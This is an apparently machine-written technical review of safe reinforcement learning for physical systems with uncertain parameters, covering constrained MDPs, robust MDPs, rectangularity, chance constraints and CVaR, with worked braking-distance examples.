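# Safe reinforcement learning when the system's dynamics are uncertain: simulators, robust models and evidence from sensors

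## Background: a learner, a simulator and unknown parameters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. Engineers have used it to train controllers for four-legged robots, robot hands and racing drones. In safe reinforcement learning, the controller must also avoid accidents or keep them rare. For a physical machine, most of the trial and error usually takes place in a simulator, which is software that computes how the machine would move. The simulator needs values for physical properties such as mass and friction, but engineers often know these only roughly, so a controller that has no accidents in the simulator can still crash the real machine.

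### The decision problem

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which divides time into steps. At each step the system is in some *state*, a list of the quantities that affect what happens next. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, these might be its speed and remaining distance. The controller then picks an *action*, such as a brake pressure. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, or a probability for each possible next state if the rule is random. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't improve this prediction once the current state and action are known.

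A *reward* is a number that scores each step, for example by the progress the vehicle makes. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. In current work it is usually a neural network. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected total reward. Most formulations discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

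Safety enters through a second number, the *cost*, which might be 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) asks for the policy π with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget d:

maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to: E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here r is the reward, c is the cost, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. E is the average over all the randomness in the starting state, the dynamics and the policy's choices. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) call this the prevalent formalism in the field and trace it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The book's publisher, Routledge, describes a controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and the book works through the control of a single-server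 queue.

The budget is easiest to read in a simple case. If a collision costs 1 and ends the run, then without discounting the expected cost equals the probability of a collision, and d = 0.01 permits one collision per hundred runs. Discounting makes late collisions count for less. Researchers choose very different budgets: *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to zero and notes that most earlier work uses positive ones, such as 25 in the benchmark suite Safety Gymnasium. Because the constraint limits an average, the best policy may even have to randomise. Suppose a fast approach has an expected cost of 0.04, a slow one has none, and d is 0.01. A policy that takes the fast approach one time in four uses up the budget exactly. (Other criteria limit the probability of an accident or the worst case instead.)

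Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that it is often more convenient to specify a reward and constraints than to produce all the desired behaviour through the reward. Their example is a factory robot arm that learns to assemble a new product and could damage itself, the plant or the people nearby. Using constraints is closely related to subtracting a penalty from the reward. Many CMDP algorithms subtract λ times the cost from the reward, and as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, they raise λ while the policy exceeds the budget d and lower it when there is slack. But an engineer can defend a limit on the amount of harm, such as "at most one collision in a thousand runs", far more easily than a weight on harm, such as "a collision is as bad as losing 340 units of progress". The right λ also depends on the dynamics, since the same λ will lead to different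 collision rates on a dry road and on ice.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) write the next state as f\*(s, a) + w, where s is the current state, a is the action, f\* is a fixed but unknown function and w is random noise. They require the expected cost to stay below a budget d under f\* itself. A policy that meets the budget under an estimate of f\* may exceed it under f\*, depending on how accurate the estimate is.

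### Training in a simulator

An untrained policy often has to make mistakes before it can improve. In a simulator, a collision only requires a restart. *SB-TRPO* explicitly assumes that violations during training happen in simulation or another contained setting, so its method concerns the safety of the finished policy.

Experience is also much easier to collect in a simulator. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for safe transfer from simulators to real robots, notes that modern simulators produce hours' worth of real-world experience in minutes on consumer graphics processors. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds that such simulators can run thousands of robots at once and repeat an experiment exactly, which no physical robot can do. Collecting data in the real world requires hardware and people, and is hard to automate.

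The drawback is that the learner optimises against whatever the simulator computes, including its errors. A policy can achieve an excellent score through behaviour that works only because the simulator is inaccurate. More ordinary failures are also common. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reports that simulators often underestimate friction, which is difficult to model, so a policy trained in simulation may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

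Most simulators have adjustable numbers for physical properties. If ξ (the Greek letter xi) stands for the whole list of them, the simulator is a function of three things:

next state = f(s, a, ξ) + noise

The list may contain masses, friction coefficients and time delays. Each setting of ξ gives a simulated world with its own dynamics, and the best-guess setting is called the *nominal model*. As and colleagues study a problem in which the learner can train in any of these simulated worlds without limit but has no access to the real system during training. The policy must stay within its cost budget from the first time it runs on the real system.

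Some entries in ξ matter far more than others. Muratore and colleagues point out that the mass of an idealised rolling ball has no effect on its motion, while the length of a pendulum is crucial for a controller balancing it.

### Randomness, unknown parameters and structural error

The word "uncertainty" covers several different things in this field, and they call for different remedies.

Some randomness, usually called *aleatoric* uncertainty, remains even when every parameter is correct. For example, wheeled and legged robots run over debris and over surfaces whose grip varies unpredictably from place to place. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators tend to omit such effects or replace them with simple bell-shaped noise, which misses how real disturbances are linked across space and time. More data can improve the estimate of how large the disturbances are, but it can't be used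 to predict exactly what the next one will be.

Uncertainty about a parameter is different, because the parameter itself may be constant. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives an example from hydrology, in which a simulator of river water quality has a fixed but unknown parameter related to surface runoff. A modeller can express this uncertainty as a confidence interval or as a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values given the data. The posterior describes the modeller's knowledge of the river, and better measurements can narrow it, so the uncertainty is called *epistemic*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link the growing interest in the distinction to safety requirements, among other things.

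Structural error is a difference between simulator and reality that no setting of ξ removes. For example, many simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, but real limbs bend and vibrate under load. Few simulators model the drop in battery voltage when the motors draw hard, so the real robot has less torque than the simulated one when it needs the most. Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* treats structural error separately from uncertainty about parameters. Its method fits a simulator's parameters to observations, tracks the remaining uncertainty about their values, and tries to correct for the mismatch that persists even at the best-fitting values.

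Structural error could also be classed as epistemic uncertainty, since it comes from a lack of knowledge, but it differs in practice from uncertainty about parameters. More data from the real machine can narrow the range of plausible parameters, but it won't add a missing battery model to the simulator. The *sim-to-real gap* is the total difference between simulated and real behaviour. It includes the effects of both wrong parameters and structural error, so a poor result on the real robot does not by itself show which caused it.

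The most common response to unknown parameters is *domain randomization*, which trains one policy in many copies of the simulator whose parameters differ at random. The engineer chooses a probability distribution over ξ, perhaps a range around each nominal value. The training software repeatedly draws ξ from this distribution and runs the policy in the resulting simulation, and the learner adjusts the policy to raise the average reward over all the draws. In a CMDP, the average cost over the draws must also stay within d, but the cost in some of the copies, or in reality, may still exceed d. Most researchers draw ξ once per run and hold it fixed, a habit for which Muratore and colleagues find no rigorous theoretical justification. Redrawing ξ at every step would make the training signal much noisier and can produce nonsensical states, such as stacked cubes that lose contact or overlap because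 their sizes have changed. The idea is older than deep learning. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators, in what was arguably the first successful transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a robot.

### A constructed example: braking on an unknown road

A small made-up case shows how these ideas fit together. A vehicle travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h), and an obstacle stands 12 m ahead. With the brakes fully on, the tyres can produce a deceleration of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². The vehicle's mass cancels out of the calculation. From speed v the stopping distance is

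v² / (2μg)

With the brakes on, the simulator for this problem reduces the speed v by μgΔt and the distance to the obstacle by vΔt over each short time step Δt. The parameter list ξ contains only μ.

Suppose we know only that μ lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The vehicle stops in 6.4 m if μ is 0.8, but needs 17.0 m if μ is 0.3. Increasing μ from 0.3 to 0.4 shortens the stopping distance by more than 4 m, while increasing it from 0.7 to 0.8 shortens it by less than 1 m. Uncertainty about μ therefore affects the stopping distance much more on slippery roads than on grippy ones.

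The kind of uncertainty the range describes also matters. If friction varies randomly from one metre of road to the next, with every value between 0.3 and 0.8 equally likely each time, good and bad patches largely cancel within a single stop, and nearly all stops end within about 2 m of 9.3 m. The running example instead assumes that the whole road has a single fixed but unknown coefficient, μ. There is then no variation along the road to cancel out, and if μ is 0.3, the vehicle needs 17.0 m for every stop. However, one well-measured stop would reveal a good deal about the next, which is not true of the patchy road.

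Structural error appears as soon as the real brakes do something that the one-line simulator leaves out. Say that the true coefficient is 0.5 and the brakes take 0.2 s to engage. The vehicle covers 2 m before it begins to slow, and it stops after 12.2 m instead of 10.2 m. An engineer who knows nothing of the delay can still match that result by lowering μ to about 0.42. But at 20 m/s the adjusted simulator predicts a stop of 48.8 m, and the real vehicle needs only 44.8 m. The delay adds a distance proportional to speed, friction adds one proportional to speed squared, and no single value of μ can reproduce both. (With a delay parameter in ξ, the same discrepancy would have been an ordinary case of an unknown parameter. What counts as structural depends on what the simulator's builders put in.)

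Because μ has a single fixed value known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.8, we cannot tell from the physics alone whether braking 12 m from the obstacle is safe. The remaining questions are how to judge an action while the parameters that decide its outcome are unknown, and how to estimate those parameters from measurements of the real system.

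## Worst-case reasoning over a set of possible models

A worst-case analysis of the vehicle 12 m from the obstacle considers only the slipperiest road that the evidence allows. At μ = 0.3 the vehicle needs 17.0 m to stop, so braking at 12 m may end in a collision. Braking from just over 17 m avoids a collision for every μ between 0.3 and 0.8, and we can conclude this without knowing which values are likely. Robust Markov decision processes apply the same reasoning to a whole policy.

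### A policy and its worst model

An *uncertainty set*, written 𝒫, is the collection of dynamics models that the engineer regards as possible. It usually surrounds the nominal model. Let R(π, P) be the expected discounted reward of policy π under dynamics P. The robust problem is

maximise over π: min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

If the real dynamics belong to 𝒫, a policy's expected reward can't fall below the inner minimum for that policy.

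Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the problem as a game. The engineer picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the member of 𝒫 under which that policy performs worst. The adversary picks only once, before the run starts, but the policy can react to everything that happens during the run. The idea goes back at least to a 1973 paper by Jay Satia and Roy Lave. In 2005, Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* showed how to solve the problem efficiently for sets with a convenient structure.

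### The robust Bellman equation

Their method adapts dynamic programming, the standard way to solve a Markov decision process with known dynamics. Dynamic programming gives each state s a value v(s), which is the expected discounted reward from that state onwards under the best policy. The Bellman equation says that this value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states, for the best available action. The robust version also looks for the worst distribution over next states. If 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions considered possible after action a in state s, then

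v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the next states s′. To solve the equation, a program starts with any guess for v, computes the right-hand side for every state, takes the results as the new guess and repeats.

Here is one such update for a made-up vehicle that is always in one of two states, "driving" or "crashed". A crashed vehicle earns nothing more, so its value is 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the initial guess for the value of driving is 10. Driving fast earns 2 per step and driving slowly earns 1, whether or not the step ends in a crash. The highest crash probability in the set for driving fast is 0.30, so the update gives 2 + 0.9 × (0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 0) = 8.30. The other entries are calculated the same way.

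| Action | Reward | Nominal crash probability | Worst crash probability | Update with nominal model | Update with worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 10.10 | 8.30 |
| Slow | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 9.82 | 9.55 |

Driving fast is the better choice under the nominal model, but driving slowly is better in the worst case. The new robust value of driving is 9.55, the larger of the two worst-case results. Grand-Clément proves that each round of updates multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 22 rounds are enough to cut it tenfold.

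In this example the robust value settles at 6.90, and slow driving is still the better action. If the nominal model is right, this protection lowers the value from 10.53 with fast driving to 8.47 with slow driving. Under the worst crash probabilities, fast driving is worth only 5.41.

### Choosing the set and its radius

𝒫(s, a) is often the set of all distributions within some distance of the nominal one. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. Total variation distance is half of that, and equals the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The worst case is therefore easy to find by moving the permitted amount of probability from the best next states to the worst one. A total variation radius of 0.2 around the nominal 0.10 for fast driving gives the 0.30 in the table.

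Neither distance accounts for how far apart the states are, which is a problem for physical systems. In a simulator without random noise, a slight change in μ may shift the vehicle's predicted position by a millimetre. The total variation distance between the two predictions is then 1, its maximum, because they put all their probability on different states. The Wasserstein distance multiplies probability by how far it has to move, so the shift counts as a millimetre. But it requires a sensible measure of distance between states, which isn't obvious when a state combines speeds, angles and temperatures.

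Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, use a more general definition, the integral probability metric. Given a class of functions of the state, it is the largest difference between any one function's averages under the two distributions. This equals total variation if the class contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, and the Wasserstein distance if it contains all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance.

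As Grand-Clément suggests, the radius can depend on how often each transition appears in the data. For an outcome with two possibilities, such as crash or no crash, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple formula. After n independent trials, the observed frequency lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), 100 trials give a radius of 0.136 and 10,000 trials give 0.014. A hundred times more data buys a radius ten times smaller. A system with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 such probabilities, and the robust guarantee needs all 500 intervals to hold at once. The simplest remedy is to divide δ by 500, which widens the radius at 100 trials each to 0.22.

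If 𝒫 contains the true dynamics with probability at least 95% over the randomness in the data, then with at least the same probability, the robust policy's return on the real system is no lower than its computed worst-case return. This is because the worst case is taken over every model in 𝒫, including the true one whenever 𝒫 contains it.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum for every state and action. This is valid only if a single model in 𝒫 can combine all these local worst cases. The assumption that one can is called *rectangularity*, because a rectangle (with sides parallel to the axes) contains every combination of its permitted horizontal and vertical coordinates.

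A set of models is *(s, a)-rectangular* if the dynamics after each state and action can vary independently of all the others. A weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, requires only that the dynamics can vary independently from state to state, so they may be linked across the actions within a state.

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable. If the set is s-rectangular, the adversary can choose the dynamics in each state independently of its choices in other states, just as a policy can choose actions. Finding the worst model for a fixed policy then means solving an ordinary Markov decision process in which the adversary's "actions" are the possible local dynamics and its reward is the engineer's loss, so the usual algorithms apply with little change.

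An example adapted from Grand-Clément's notes shows how (s, a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets differ. A controller repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with probability p, the other with probability 1 − p. The good state gives a reward of 1, the alternative gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Suppose p can take any value from 0 to 1. Under an (s, a)-rectangular set, both actions can fail at once, so the guaranteed return is 0. If a single p governs both actions, the set is s-rectangular, and a controller that picks each action half the time reaches the good state half the time whatever p is. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees a return of 2.37.

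An (s, a)-rectangular set always has a best policy that takes a single action in each state, but the best policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise.

The shape of the set also affects whether a controller benefits from memory. Suppose p is known to be either 0 or 1. A controller can then guess once, see where it ends up and choose correctly from then on, which guarantees 4.29. This policy needs memory because the right action depends on what happened in the first round. The advantage disappears if p may also be 0.5, because both actions then lead to the good state half the time and the controller can learn nothing useful. Grand-Clément proves that memory is never needed for s-rectangular sets that are closed and *convex*, meaning that they contain every average of their members.

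Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be intractable. The notes present a proof based on the problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. The proof constructs a set of dynamics in which a fixed policy's worst-case return reaches a certain value exactly when such a trip exists. Any fast general method for computing worst-case returns would therefore also solve the network problem quickly, which computer scientists widely believe is impossible. Without rectangularity, the best policy may also depend on where the system starts. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the best policy always takes the same action in a certain state if the system starts there, but must randomise in that state if a coin toss decides between two starting points.

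### Why physical parameters break the assumption

A robot's mass affects its motion in every state, and is the same when the robot climbs a step as when it lands. Likewise, the friction coefficient μ in the braking example is the same at 10 m/s as at 5 m/s. An uncertainty set that comes from varying a physical parameter is therefore usually not rectangular. To use the robust Bellman equation, an engineer has to add to the set every model that uses different parameter values in different states.

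Enlarging the set sometimes does no harm. For a vehicle braking in a straight line, the lowest μ is the worst at every speed, so the enlarged set has the same worst case as the original. Enlarging the set can do harm when different values are worst at different moments. For a tall van that has to brake and then swerve, low friction lengthens the braking distance, while high friction can make the van tip over in the swerve because its tyres grip instead of sliding. A rectangular set includes a road that is icy during the braking and dry during the swerve, although the real road has the same grip throughout.

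A small constructed example puts numbers on the difference. A task has two stages and an unknown parameter θ between 0 and 1. The task fails with probability 0.1θ in stage one and, if it gets that far, with probability 0.1(1 − θ) in stage two. For a single θ, the total failure probability is

1 − (1 − 0.1θ)(1 − 0.1(1 − θ)) = 0.1 − 0.01θ(1 − θ)

which is 10% when θ is 0 or 1 and slightly less in between. A rectangular set can use θ = 1 in stage one and θ = 0 in stage two. The failure probability is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. If the safety requirement is a failure probability of at most 15%, the task meets it for every possible value of θ and fails it under the rectangular analysis.

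The gap grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task has ten stages and a fixed total risk is divided among them in unknown proportions, so that stage i fails with probability 0.1θᵢ and the θᵢ add up to 1. The true probability of failure over the whole task never exceeds 10%, but a rectangular set allows every stage to fail with probability 0.1, which gives a total of 65%.

The rectangular test can only overestimate the risk, because the rectangular set contains all the original models. A policy that passes is therefore safe for every fixed value of the parameter, but a policy that fails may be safe too. If the parameter can change during a task, for instance because the robot picks up a load or the road surface changes, the 19% may be the right answer.

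Several researchers have looked for sets between the two extremes. In 2012, Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed one, called "lightning does not strike twice", that limits the number of states where the dynamics may depart from the nominal model. Ma and colleagues describe such coupled sets as a way to avoid excessive conservatism.

### Adding a cost budget

In a robust constrained Markov decision process, the policy has to stay within its cost budget under every model in the set:

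maximise over π: min over P in 𝒫 of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to: max over P in 𝒫 of E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The model that gives the lowest reward need not be the one that gives the highest cost, so the calculation may combine two models that can't both be correct. This also undermines the penalty method, which adjusts the weight λ on cost until the policy meets the budget. The method relies on *strong duality*, meaning that the best value obtainable under the constraint equals the value of the penalised problem with the right λ. Ma and colleagues show that strong duality can fail in the robust problem.

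Their counterexample has two states, which can be pictured as a machine's workbench and an inspection station. The machine earns 1 for each step at the bench but must also spend some time at the station. At the bench, it can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with probability p, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and after each step at the station the machine returns to the bench. The worst value of p for earnings is 0.25, because the machine then leaves the bench most often, while the worst for inspection is 0.75, because it then leaves least often.

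Take γ = 0.5 and require a worst-case discounted inspection time of at least 0.1. The best policy that makes a fresh random choice at each step tries to leave about 42% of the time and earns 1.727. A penalised problem never selects this policy. Whatever the weight λ, its solution is either never to leave, which breaks the requirement, or always to try, which earns only 1.455. The best bound that the penalty method can give is 1.755, so the duality gap is about 0.027. (The paper itself prints a gap of 21/22, but for a required inspection time of 1. No policy in the example can guarantee more than 0.22, so the printed figure doesn't describe a solvable problem. The gap at 0.1 is much smaller but still proves the point.)

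The failure depends on which policies are allowed. If the machine may toss a weighted coin once, before the run, to decide whether it will always try to leave or never try, it can meet the requirement and earn the full 1.755. Ma and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues proved strong duality in 2024 by considering a different space of policies. Ma and colleagues also caution that an algorithm based on λ might still find the best policy even when there is a gap.

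The paper's own algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), does not use λ. At each step it estimates the worst-case values of the reward and each constraint. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a tolerance, the algorithm updates the policy to improve that constraint. If the constraints hold but the reward has dropped below the best level so far, it updates the policy to improve the reward. It also records the best policy that has met all the requirements and returns it at the end.

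The theoretical guarantee is weaker than in the first version of the paper. Readers on the public review site OpenReview found an error in the proof, and the corrected result includes an extra term proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between any two models in the set. After T steps, the reward falls short of the best possible by an amount of order 1/√T + c, and the constraint violation is of the same order. More training shrinks the 1/√T term but not the c term, so the safety guarantee is weakest when the uncertainty is largest.

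In the first experiment, a program crosses a grid of 4 by 6 squares to reach a target. Hitting an obstacle or leaving the grid adds 1 to the cost, and the expected cost must stay below 0.2. Moves always succeed during training but sometimes slip during the test. CRPO, a 2021 algorithm that handles constraints but ignores model uncertainty, learned the shortest path, which passes close to the obstacles. RRPO learned a longer and safer path.

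The second experiment used Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Ma and colleagues added a cost for exceeding a speed of 0.06 and raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003 in the test. Both algorithms reached the goal under normal gravity, and RRPO incurred much less cost than the other algorithm under the stronger gravity. RRPO trained with an (s, a)-rectangular set around the nominal model, while the test changed a single parameter that acts in every state. The result suggests that training against a rectangular set can help when a physical parameter changes, but it doesn't show how much reward RRPO lost because the set didn't match that kind of change.

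A third experiment compared RRPO with two other robust algorithms on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use. One ignored the limit and got the highest reward by exceeding it. RRPO stayed within the limit and got a higher reward than the second algorithm, which relied on λ. All three experiments took place in simulation.

### Robustness when the set is unknown

RRPO needs an uncertainty set before training begins. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) study the case where the engineer doesn't have one. They first train a policy, called the guide, to move around safely in a simulator. During training they disturb its actions, for example by mixing in random noise, on the theory that a different mass or friction has a similar effect. The guide then protects a second policy, the student, while the student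 learns a task under different dynamics. The student is in control until it incurs a cost, after which the guide takes over for the rest of the run.

They prove that a guide will be safe in the new setting if it is safe for every model within a large enough distance of the simulator and the two settings match in certain ways. But they can calculate how much distance a given amount of noise gives only in special cases, so they had to rely on tests.

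The tests used a small robot, simulated in Safety-Gymnasium, that can move forwards and backwards and steer. The three tasks get harder, with one hazard in the first, five in the second, and eight hazards plus eight movable obstacles in the third. Zubia and colleagues evaluated each guide on an 8 by 8 grid of conditions, with mass and friction each ranging from 0.5 to 1.5 times the training value. The table shows the expected cost for a guide trained without noise and one trained with 29% random noise in its actions.

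| Task | Cost budget | Worst case, no noise | Worst case, with noise | Grid average, no noise | Grid average, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 805.1 | 3.2 | 316.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 862.6 | 95.7 | 268.6 | 18.1 |
| 3 | 25 | 536.9 | 859.0 | 89.3 | 168.2 |

Noise helped enormously in the first task, helped in the second without bringing the cost within budget, and made the results worse in the third. More noise did not reliably make a guide safer. In the first task, a guide with 12% noise had a worst-case cost of 873.5. Zubia and colleagues trained only one batch of guides and do not draw conclusions about the right amount of noise. Of all the guides in their tables, including those trained against an adversary that chose harmful disturbances, only two stayed within budget in the worst case, both in the first task.

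A robust guide doesn't always lower a student's cost during training. Zubia and colleagues compared the cost in a guided student's first round of training with that of a student learning alone. In the second task, with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, the guide with 29% noise removed nearly all the excess cost. In the first task, under the worst conditions, one type of student trained with the guide whose worst-case cost was only 3.2 had a cost 195% higher than a student without a guide. With a different type of student, the cost was 63% lower. In every case, the "real" setting was another simulation with altered mass and friction.

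### The charge of over-caution

Zubia and colleagues point out that a robot that does nothing is often safe under every possible model. They had to give their guides a bonus for moving around, since otherwise the guides would probably have learned to stand still. The main complaint about worst-case methods is that they sacrifice too much performance to protect against models that are unlikely or even impossible, and standing still is an extreme example. In the braking example, lowering the smallest possible μ from 0.3 to 0.1 to allow for ice increases the required distance from 17 m to 51 m, however rare ice may be. If the set of models is wide enough, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraints.

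The engineer can choose how cautious the policy is. A confidence level determines the radius of the set of models, and the resulting policy's guarantee holds with at least that probability. If the policy is too cautious, the engineer can accept a lower confidence level or collect more data, and collecting data usually helps more. With 100 trials, going from 95% to 80% confidence reduces the radius in Hoeffding's inequality from 0.136 to 0.107, while 400 trials at 95% reduce it to 0.068. The engineer can also apply the worst case only to the cost constraint and maximise the reward under the nominal model, so that caution affects performance only where safety is at stake.

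This reply answers the complaint about unlikely models better than the one about impossible models. The confidence level is a lower bound, so the policy may be much safer than it indicates. In the two-stage task, an engineer who knew nothing about θ could still be certain that the failure probability was at most 10%, but the rectangular analysis would give 19%. A better set would fix this, but it may make the worst case much harder to compute.

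A large set also doesn't protect against errors outside it. If the brakes take 0.2 s to engage, the vehicle needs 19 m to stop on the slipperiest road. If the simulator leaves out this delay, a policy that is guaranteed to stop within 17 m in simulation for every μ from 0.3 to 0.8 will hit the obstacle on that road.

Worst-case reasoning doesn't account for how likely each model is. An engineer who knows that one road in a thousand is icy gets the same answer as one who knows that half of them are. Using that knowledge requires a probability distribution over the models and a criterion such as the average cost, the probability of exceeding the budget, or a risk measure between the average and the worst case.

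## When an action counts as safe under uncertain parameters

Suppose the engineer has good reason to treat every μ between 0.3 and 0.8 as equally likely. The vehicle is again travelling at 10 m/s with its brakes fully on, 12 m from the obstacle. It will stop in time for some of these values of μ and hit the obstacle for others, so the engineer needs a rule for deciding whether braking at this point counts as safe. The table applies five common criteria, assuming for the probability criterion that the engineer accepts a 10% chance of a collision.

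| Criterion | Result at 10 m/s | Safe from 12 m? | Highest speed allowed | Collision chance at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model (μ = 0.55) | stops in 9.3 m | yes | 11.4 m/s | 50% |
| Average stopping distance | 10.0 m | yes | 11.0 m/s | 42% |
| Probability of a collision | 25% | no | 9.1 m/s | 10% |
| Mean of the worst tenth of cases | 15.7 m | no | 8.7 m/s | 5% |
| Worst case (μ = 0.3) | 17.0 m | no | 8.4 m/s | 0% |

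### Judging by one model or by an average

The nominal criterion relies only on the best guess of the parameters, an approach control engineers call certainty equivalence. This is reasonable only if errors in the guess hardly affect the outcome. *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi et al., 2026) describes control systems in which one module estimates the parameters and the controller treats the estimate as the truth. Ordinary safe reinforcement learning in a single simulator does much the same.

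The average criterion needs a probability distribution over the parameters and assumes that good results on some roads make up for bad results on others. Domain randomization uses this criterion. Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, call it the prior semantics. The environment is drawn once from a known distribution, and the controller is not told which one was drawn.

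Whether a manoeuvre counts as safe can depend on what the engineer averages. Averaging stopping distances lets a 6.4 m stop on a grippy road offset a 17.0 m stop on a slippery one, even though the spare metres on the first road don't prevent the collision on the second. If the cost is instead 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the average cost is 0.25, which exceeds any sensible limit.

The average also has to be over outcomes, because averaging the models themselves can make a dangerous policy look safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an abstract example. A robot behind a door that is either permanently locked or permanently unlocked, with equal probability, faces the same problem. In the averaged model, each push opens the door with probability one half, so a robot that keeps pushing is almost certain to get out. In reality, there is a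 one-half chance that it stays trapped however often it pushes.

### Limiting the probability of failure

The probability criterion is usually a *chance constraint*. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) defines this as a requirement that the total discounted cost of a run stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ. It can be much stricter than a limit on the expected cost. If a policy has a cost of zero in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,000 in the other, its expected cost is 10, which meets a budget of 25, but one run in a hundred has a cost 40 times the budget. Because the constraint applies to the whole run, the paper lets the policy depend on more than the current state, for example on the cost so far.

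In that definition, the dynamics are fixed and the probability comes from randomness within the run. The *percentile criterion* of Erick Delage and Shie Mannor applies a probability to the models instead. As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents it, the problem is to find a policy π and the highest number y such that

Pr( R(π, P) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε

where P is a model drawn from the posterior and R(π, P) is the policy's expected return under that model.

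The difference matters for a fleet of vehicles. If each road has one fixed μ, a 25% chance of a collision means that vehicles collide at every stop on a quarter of the roads and never on the rest. If the outcome of each stop were independently random, vehicles would collide at one stop in four, on average, on every road. With a budget of 0.01 expected collisions, the policy exceeds the budget on a quarter of the roads in the first case and on all of them in the second.

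The percentile problem is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method is unlikely to exist. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) approaches it by solving the robust problem from the previous section with an uncertainty set based on the posterior. For 90% confidence in the braking example, the engineer would discard the slipperiest tenth of the roads and plan for μ = 0.35, where the vehicle needs 14.6 m to stop.

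A probability limit doesn't account for how bad the failures are. The vehicle reaches the obstacle at about 1 m/s if μ is 0.42 and at 5.4 m/s if μ is 0.3, but each counts as one collision.

### Conditional value at risk

The mean of the worst tenth of cases is an example of *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure that is widely used in finance. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, give the formula

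CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + (1/α) E[ max(Z − w, 0) ] }

where Z is a cost and α is the fraction of worst cases to average. For a continuous quantity such as the stopping distance, the best w is the threshold at which the worst fraction begins. With α = 0.1 this is 14.6 m. Stops in the worst tenth exceed it by 1.15 m on average, which gives 15.7 m. With α = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, 10.0 m, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst case, 17.0 m.

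Rare disasters raise CVaR in proportion to their likelihood and severity. Suppose one road in a hundred is icy, with μ = 0.1 and a stopping distance of 51 m, while the rest are as before. The threshold for the worst tenth rises only from 14.6 m to 14.8 m. CVaR rises from 15.7 m to 19.3 m, and the worst case rises to 51 m.

CVaR can also be interpreted as a restricted worst case. An adversary may change the probabilities of the roads, but may not make any road more than 1/α times as likely as before. CVaR is the highest average cost the adversary can cause. With α = 0.1, the adversary moves all the probability onto the slipperiest tenth of the roads.

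Chow and colleagues extend this result to whole runs. The adversary may now alter the transition probabilities at every step, but the product of the factors by which it changes them along a run may not exceed 1/α. If α is 0.1 and it makes one unlucky transition ten times as likely, it can't inflate the next one. They contrast this with applying a risk measure again at every step, which is equivalent to a rectangular robust problem and very conservative.

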